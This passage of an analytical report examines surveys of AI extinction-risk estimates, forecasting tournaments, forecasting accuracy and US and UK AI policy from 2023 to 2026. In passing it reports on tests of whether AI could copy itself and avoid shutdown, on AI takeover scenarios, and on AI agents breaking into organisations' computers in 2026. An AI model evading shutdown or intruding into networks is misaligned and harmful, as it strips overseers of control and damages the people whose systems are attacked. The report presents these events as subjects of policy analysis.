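Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect if the arguments themselves had an effect, since people who had already heard them had presumably taken them into account. The four groups began with similar estimates, so the more familiar groups had about as much room to rise as the newcomers. However, the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds may have underestimated how much they had known before, which would make the pattern look stronger than it was.

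The fall among the ten self-described experts is due to two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but acknowledge that the evidence is weak. The safer conclusion is that none of the ten became more worried.

The paper's abstract leads with the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. Participants chose from seven ranges, so the 20-point rise means only that the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one. That can happen when just a few people near the middle choose a higher range. The average, which rose by 6.4 points, is a better guide to how much the audience changed.

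The average rise of 6.4 points covers only the 89 people who took both surveys, about half of the audience. Another 40 took only the first survey, 24 took only the second, and about 27 took neither. If none of these 91 people changed their view, the average rise for the whole audience would be 6.4 × 89 ÷ 180, or about 3.2 points. They may have changed their views as much as the others did, but people who found the talk unconvincing had less reason to stay and fill in a form, so 6.4 points is more likely to be too high than too low.

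The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Their initial average estimate was three times that of the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey, although those researchers weren't told to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience may have been unusually open to Soares's case. A random group of Bostonians might have changed their estimates less, or they might have changed them more because the argument was new to them.

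A demand effect is a serious possibility too. Participants knew the organisers would compare their answers before and after, and they gave the second set straight after hearing an author explain why everyone might die. Anonymity reduces the pressure to please him but doesn't remove it. Soares is also a co-author of the study and president of an institute that campaigns on the danger, so he had an obvious interest in the result. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the paper lists most of these limitations, but someone with no stake in the book should run the survey next time.

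Kestin and Soares give large likelihood ratios, such as 512 to 1 for the people who had heard only a little. Nine of those people changed their estimates, all upwards. If they had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of this would have been one in 2⁹, or one in 512. The ratio is strong evidence against that assumption, but it doesn't favour persuasion over politeness, because nine people who wanted to please the speaker would give the same ratio.

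The paper also treats a rise in confidence as evidence of real belief change. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident. But an audience that hears one fluent speaker for an hour might well feel surer whether or not he is right. Kestin raised objections, but Soares could answer each one, whereas in Toronto specialists argued both sides.

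### Months of debate among forecasters

Soares's listeners had about an hour with the arguments, while the 169 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, along with superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The organisers offered money for explanations that persuaded others.

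AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed. The median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38% (*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*). *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" after the participants had exchanged millions of words.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled working in a team of mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Others thought belonging to a team made people stubborn. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who remained may have been unusually committed to their views. In the expert group, 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

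The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more contact between them. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned group. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

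The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The definition was narrow, covering only extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and fed wouldn't count, although many people would call it an existential catastrophe.

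The gap between the concerned group and the sceptics narrowed by about five points, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. The sceptics' arguments don't fully explain that change. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and that three of those six attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. Growing public alarm reassured these experts because they thought a worried society would take more care.

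Some convergence would have been likely even without discussion, because the organisers had picked people for their extreme views, and people with extreme answers tend to give slightly more moderate ones when asked again. This makes the sceptics' lack of movement more striking, though an estimate of 0.10% could not fall much.

### Why the forecasters didn't converge

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely, and both gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

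The groups disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the danger over the next thousand years were closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries.

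The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one.

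Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how little even a good crux can change an estimate. A concerned person who starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The probability-weighted average is still 25%, as it has to be if the person is consistent. A sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an alarming development would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. Even if each person got the news unwelcome to their side, they would still disagree, at 6.2% and 3.37%.

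Learning the answer to the METR question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement therefore concerned things that nobody would observe by 2030. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Neither starting point is foolish, and exchanging arguments about AI doesn't settle which one to use.

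One commentator thought the concerned group's trust in long arguments might come from the position they hold rather than a habit of mind. Anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can simply point to the past. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. He argued that if a complicated case fails to persuade smart people with good track records, that is evidence against it, unless those people have some bias of their own.

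Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That fits the idea of elite cues, though Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mainly take a peer's change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared.

The disagreement over probabilities didn't always extend to what people should do. One sceptic described a 1% risk as high. Another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A poll of p(doom) would put these two sceptics in the opposite camp from people whose policies they might support.

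### How the short-term forecasts turned out

If one side had been much better at predicting the near future, listeners would have a reason to trust its view of the more distant future. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

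| Result that AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A ratio of 2 or 3 to 1 in the experts' favour, roughly what the averages give, is a fair measure of how far the results should shift a reader's trust in forecasts of AI progress. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes the four events were independent. All four depended mostly on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would miss every time.

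Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, though experts were further off on green technology. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple forecast of no change. People who had done well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who had done badly.

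More recent forecasts show the same error. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

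The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts, but it had reached 94% by September.

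Forecasts of AI's economic effects were more accurate, at least for the economy as a whole. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large change in output or employment by now, and they were right. Superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd had argued in 2025 that AI as capable as people might arrive by 2030, so he had some interest in finding the doubters wrong. But he was open about his own misses, and many of the results are easy to check. The pessimists' best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), instead overestimated the pace of progress. It described superintelligence arriving during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the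 scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

It is still unclear who is right about extinction. The forecasters in the 2023 project agreed that very powerful AI was likely this century but disagreed about what it would do. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI has improved much faster than expected and still think that killing everyone would be extremely hard. Faster progress does weaken one of the sceptics' reasons for calm, that the dangerous period was centuries away. Asking the same 22 people again would be useful, because the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are closer than anything available in 2023 to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for.

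### An experiment that would separate the causes

The results suggest that hearing a case for danger without a reply tends to raise estimates a little, mostly among people new to the subject, and that a reply can cancel or reverse the rise. People with settled views seem to barely change their estimates, however long they listen. The time spent on the subject doesn't predict the size of the change. A paragraph raised the average estimate by about a point and an hour with Soares raised it by about six, while 80 hours of work changed the median sceptic's estimate by 0.02 of a point.

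But nobody randomly assigned people to hear a reply, and the audiences differed in almost every other way too. The forecasters had thought about probability for years, the Harvard audience had come to hear about a frightening book, and the participants in the AI Impacts polls had answered a quick survey.

An older experiment shows how researchers could go further. In *To debate or not debate*, Morin (2018) gave American students extracts from real debates on climate change, evolution or genetically modified food. Morin kept the words the same within each subject but randomly described the sceptic as a scientist, a politician, a religious figure or the president of an organisation. The debates could change readers' views, but the effects depended on the subject.

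Morin's study also shows what to avoid. Among the 305 students who finished, 97 failed a check on which subject they had read about or who the sceptic was supposed to be. Removing them left 208 people for 12 versions, or about 17 each, far too few to detect a small effect. Each extract also had an added sentence about the scientific consensus, but no such consensus exists on existential risk from AI.

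For AI, researchers could recruit a probability sample and vary three things at random. Participants would hear either an argument that AI is dangerous or an equally long talk about something unrelated. Then they would hear either an optimist's reply or more neutral material. The introduction would name a famous scientist, a company head or nobody as the source of the argument. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers could use an argument that both the scientist and the company head have made, and have the same actor read it every time.

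Suppose the average estimate were 20% among people who heard neither side, 26% after the argument alone, 19% after the reply alone and 21% after both. The argument would then raise the estimate by six points on its own but by only two, from 19% to 21%, among people who also heard the reply, so the reply would have removed two-thirds of the argument's effect. If the argument alone raised the estimate by nine points when listeners thought Hinton was speaking, the extra three would come from his name.

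Such an experiment would have to be large. If individual estimates typically lie about 25 points from the average, researchers need around 1,100 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between the groups' averages. To detect whether a reply changes the argument's effect by three points, they need about 8,700 people in total, because this requires four groups instead of two. They would need even more people to compare speakers as well.

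Researchers should ask only half of the participants for an estimate beforehand, to test whether giving a first estimate changes the second. None of the earlier studies could check this. Some people should answer in percentages and others in odds, since an effect that appears in only one format may reflect the question's format more than the listener's beliefs. Another group could hear the pessimist respond to the reply, because the person who speaks last may have an advantage. Everyone should also give an estimate a month later, after they have had time to forget who was speaking.

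## From public concern to political decisions

In 2023, several governments acted on experts' warnings about AI within months. By early 2025 the American and British governments were talking mainly about growth and competition, although about half of American adults were still more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 2026).

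### The first response

On 26 October 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he didn't think people should lose sleep over it yet. The following week he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them.

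The declaration did not require any signatory to pass a law. Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and he instead set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In a speech in London that week, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, argued for a broader meaning of "existential". She asked whether the threat is not existential for an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

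President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly five times the estimated total for GPT-4, and to share the results of their safety tests. The models covered included any that could escape human oversight through deception, but much of the order dealt with immediate harms such as fraud and discrimination. A new president could revoke the order with a signature. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but hadn't finalised it when Biden left office.

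### What local officials thought

Surveys of politicians are rarer than surveys of voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, cities and townships, one in spring 2022 (524 people) and one in May and June 2023 (504 people). The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties narrowed from 32 points to 16.

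The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects up to 2100. The share expecting positive effects fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share expecting negative effects rose from 35% to 55%. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points in random samples of this size, so officials' views very probably changed. But as with the jump in public concern, Hatz and colleagues can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from other influences in that period.

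These results are some evidence that politicians shared the public's worry. However, local officials don't write federal law, and 57% of them thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. Supporting regulation is easier when somebody else would have to draft it and answer for its effects. 30% felt well enough informed to make such decisions, while 52% did not.

Democratic and Republican officials expected similar effects from AI and disagreed mainly about what to do. Democrats gave more support to almost every policy in the survey, from audits of hiring software to higher corporate taxes. Of all officials surveyed, 72% wanted rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, and 80% wanted stricter data privacy.

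Members of Congress introduced 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before, but passed no comprehensive law. State legislators introduced 191 and enacted 14, mostly on specific uses such as faked political advertisements. Good surveys of legislators after mid-2023 are scarce, so evidence of politicians' later views comes mostly from their statements and votes.

### The turn towards growth

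California came closest to a law on catastrophic risk. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models whose training cost over $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

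Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. In the month before the veto, he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including several against immediate harms such as deepfakes. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

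National priorities had begun to change before Donald Trump returned to office. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer recommended raising federal spending on AI research to at least $32 billion a year. Six days before he left office, Biden ordered federal agencies to make land available for AI data centres. But Trump made a much sharper break. He revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day, 20 January 2025, and three days later signed his own, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

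On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the summit in Paris he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed. The British government gave a different reason from Vance's, saying the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

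Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute dropped its focus on bias, an immediate harm, but kept most of its work on catastrophic harms, although commentators often treat the new name as a retreat from existential risk. That July it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. The government retreated further on legislation. The Labour Party had promised in 2024 to bring in binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

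Republicans in Washington also tried to stop states from regulating AI. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

Senators voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium on state AI rules, but not all of them supported regulating AI. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed and the outcome was clear. Several Republicans objected to it mainly because it would have overridden state laws protecting children and musicians, or because they thought the federal government shouldn't overrule the states at all. The vote showed that a sweeping ban on state rules had too little support to survive, but it didn't put any federal rules in place. In December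 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The case for the turn

Supporters of the new approach did not think it ignored the public. Vance argued that heavy regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that AI would make workers more productive and better paid. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, the government should check whether the rules would protect the public or the company. Cruz compared AI with the internet, which grew rapidly in the 1990s while the American government regulated it lightly. In Britain, where incomes had grown very slowly since the financial crisis, ministers saw AI as one of the few ways to raise productivity.

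They also complained, reasonably, that a large company can pay lawyers to help it follow 50 sets of state rules, while a start-up may not be able to. Hatz and colleagues, who have no obvious sympathy for deregulation, also warn that a patchwork of state laws could create uncertainty for businesses and consumers. This is a good argument for a single national law but a weaker one for the moratorium, which would have suspended state rules and put almost nothing in their place.

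The Trump administration still acknowledged some dangers. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for testing advanced models for national security risks and for research into understanding and controlling those models. A supporter could reasonably say the government was still dealing with the most serious threats and had dropped only the rules that slowed companies down.

The claim that people wanted this balance is harder to defend. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Such conjoint experiments show which features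 make people choose a proposal.

Putting safety first raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, roughly the difference between winning 56% and 44% of the choices. This was about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The effect was among the strongest in the United States, Britain and Germany, and too weak in China to rule out chance. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach fits public preferences worst of the approaches they compared, even among American respondents. The samples came from a commercial panel, and the proposals left out costs such as slower growth, which politicians have to consider.

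People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others. If legislators resemble this group, their own opinions may explain a little of the gap. But this group also favoured putting governments rather than companies in charge more than others did, which is the opposite of what the United States did in 2025.

### Why worry cost politicians few votes

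Public concern about AI can influence politicians only if some people vote on it. Suppose 60% of voters want stricter rules on AI, but only one in a hundred of them would change their vote over it. A politician who relaxes the rules loses 0.6% of the vote, which a popular position on petrol prices could easily win back. If one in ten would change their vote, the loss is 6%, enough to decide most close elections. The two cases look the same in a poll that measures only support for stricter rules.

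AI was clearly not a major issue for voters in the 2024 presidential election. Voters in the main exit poll chose the issue that mattered most to them from a list of five. Democracy (34%) and the economy (32%) came far ahead of abortion, immigration and foreign policy. AI was not on the list, so the poll didn't measure how many would have chosen it, but the pollsters evidently didn't expect it to decide many votes.

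Voters who do care about AI may also find that neither party offers what they want. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. In that survey, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Almost nobody in that poll declined to choose, so many respondents would probably have preferred to say "neither".

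AI's low priority among voters can't explain the turn in policy by itself, because AI was not a decisive issue in 2023 either, when Sunak and Biden acted. It explains why they could take up the subject without much pressure from voters and their successors could drop it without losing much support, but something else must have determined the direction of policy.

AI's salience seems to have risen by 2026, partly because of data centres, an issue unrelated to extinction. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that data centres became prominent in major races before the midterm elections. Residents can blame a particular politician for a local data centre, but not for a loss of control that may happen years from now.

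### Rivalry with China

Trump and his allies most often justified the new approach by pointing to China. They argued that if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the world would get the same dangerous technology under a less friendly government. This is a serious argument against a long pause by only one country, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report incidents or share test results, which takes little time compared with training a model.

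The timing also counts against rivalry as the main cause. In 2023 the United States was already restricting sales of advanced chips to China, yet it signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China. Washington was most alarmed by the release of R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order the same day, but Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months earlier. R1 may have strengthened the case for moving fast, but it can't have caused the repeal.

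By 2026, Republicans were more persuaded by the argument about competing with China than the public as a whole. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did. Respondents rated each goal separately, so the survey doesn't show which they would choose if the two conflicted. Someone who believes that China would otherwise win might accept less caution. China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, though largely to control political content. Trump nevertheless wrote in September 2026 that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

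### Money and advisers

The AI industry's presence in Washington grew quickly. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

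That fund came too late to explain the decisions of January and February 2025. Earlier donations are a more plausible explanation, since Andreessen backed Trump from July 2024 and gave money to his campaign. But Elon Musk, by far the largest donor on Trump's side, spent more than $250 million, and he had signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047. If donations alone determined policy, the administration should have been more worried about existential risk than it was. Musk may have cared more about other issues, which would be another example of the low salience of AI risk.

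The companies' record in legislatures is also mixed. They helped defeat SB 1047, though we can't know whether Newsom would have signed it without their opposition. Several wanted Congress to override state laws, and they lost 99 to 1. This fits older research on American lobbying by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues, who followed 98 issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They found that the better-funded side did not reliably win, but the side defending existing policy usually did. Companies that oppose any federal AI law therefore have the easier task while none exists.

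Companies can also shape a law by writing a version of it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, examined a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. He found it much weaker than the main bill then before Congress, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. His criticism is significant because he usually favours strong safety rules, which Anthropic says it wants too. The draft shows why lawmakers should assess a company's proposed legislation separately from its essays, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's public warnings were insincere.

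Advisers had more direct access than lobbyists. Trump put the investor David Sacks in charge of AI policy and hired Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, as a senior adviser. Vance's warning in Paris about dominant companies closely resembled Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. However, presidents choose advisers they expect to agree with, and Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order before he made either appointment. The advisers probably influenced the details of the policy more than its direction.

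In Britain, the technology investor Matt Clifford advised two successive prime ministers on AI. He helped organise the Bletchley summit for Sunak, then wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 for Keir Starmer. Its 50 recommendations were mainly about computing power, data and adoption. Clifford didn't have to change his mind about the danger to write the plan, because Starmer had asked him a different question.

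### Warnings without a catastrophe

By January 2025 companies had released several models more capable than GPT-4, the limit proposed in the pause letter, and no disaster had followed. Many people had also feared that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers don't catch everything, but there was little sign that fakes were as widespread as some had predicted.

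Officials used this argument. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company had suddenly raced ahead of the others. Amodei, who feared the dangers himself, thought extreme demands in 2023 had provoked a backlash. Their accounts make it plausible that the quiet months weakened the campaigners' position, but neither shows that unfulfilled predictions changed a particular decision.

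The absence of a catastrophe should not have changed a careful forecaster's mind much. Suppose someone in 2023 gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and spread it evenly over the 77 years. The first two years would account for only 0.26 of those ten percentage points. After two years without a catastrophe, the estimate should be

(10% × 75/77) ÷ (1 − 10% × 2/77) ≈ 9.8%

Someone who had expected most of the risk to fall in 2023 and 2024 would have to lower their estimate far more, but few prominent scientists had expected that. The extinction statement gave no date. A politician who heard "extinction" and "urgent" in the same news report could still have expected something to happen soon, and concluded after an uneventful year that the scientists were exaggerating.

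### How the parties changed places

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mostly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that this gap had disappeared by June 2025. In September 2026, Pew announced that Democrats had become more worried than Republicans.

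YouGov found larger gaps that month on questions about danger, as reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The second compares liberals and conservatives, who overlap with the two parties but aren't identical to them.

| Opinion | Survey | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
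| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | YouGov, 2023 | 42% | 45% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | YouGov, 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |

One explanation is that people worry more about AI when they distrust the president responsible for it. Republicans were more worried under Biden, and Democrats became more worried under Trump. Democrats also became less confident in regulation under Trump. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February they had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Answers to that question partly reflect what people think of the government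 in power.

Distrust of the president explains why the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose by 19 points, though not why the share of conservatives fell by only one point after Trump's return. If people were following their leaders, as Zaller's theory of elite cues predicts, liberals did so much more than conservatives. It may have been too early for conservatives to follow Trump, because his post calling the danger a hoax appeared only that month.

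Opinions of AI companies also divided by party. The Washington Times (2026) reports from the Axios Harris reputation survey that Republicans and Democrats viewed the companies about equally in 2024, but that by May 2026 Republicans liked them much more. Asked about AI itself, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion had become more positive over the past year. The Democratic figure is compatible with the party's growing worry about AI, since people can find chatbots increasingly useful and still fear what later systems will do.

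The parties remained close on what the government should achieve. In the AP-NORC survey, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and technological innovation. They disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries. The local officials of 2022 and 2023, by contrast, had similar expectations of AI's effects across party lines but favored different policies. The AP-NORC questions were about goals, and people who agree on human control may still disagree about a bill meant to secure it.

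### What politicians did in 2026

The September polls followed alarming news about AI. In July, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and in early September current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it, and they were hopeful about AI's contribution to science. Ten days later, AP-NORC surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 people and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow.

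The news may have raised these figures and Quinnipiac's from the same month. But the majority who thought AI was moving too fast included 54% of Republicans, so Trump disagreed with many of his own voters. Only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI.

The news also affected Congress. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. They wrote that incidents involving "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the threat to computer networks. In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran promoted a bill that would require AI systems to have a human-operated off switch. Solender observes that the two parties now cooperate mostly after crises, and that most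 bills depend on such cooperation because they need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the Senate signed by organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. Many of them work mainly on consumer protection or children's issues, whereas in 2023 existential risk had been a concern of specialised groups.

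Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the midterm elections, and said that Congress should not smother American innovation. Trump went further, denying the danger itself and asking when business leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.

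The White House nevertheless became more involved. On 29 September it announced an agreement with AI companies, which Vance presented as a better method than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). Researchers already used the new term in a narrower sense, so the change may make their warnings harder to follow.

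A few days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force". He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). By December the task force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. This requirement is close to one of the demands in the campaigners' letter, although Trump had called the danger a hoax less than three months before. Because the deadline is not a law, the administration can withdraw it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

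In early December, members of Congress had three major bills on advanced AI before them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would leave to the companies:

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main difference |
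| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and developers are liable for unintended actions that affect others |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

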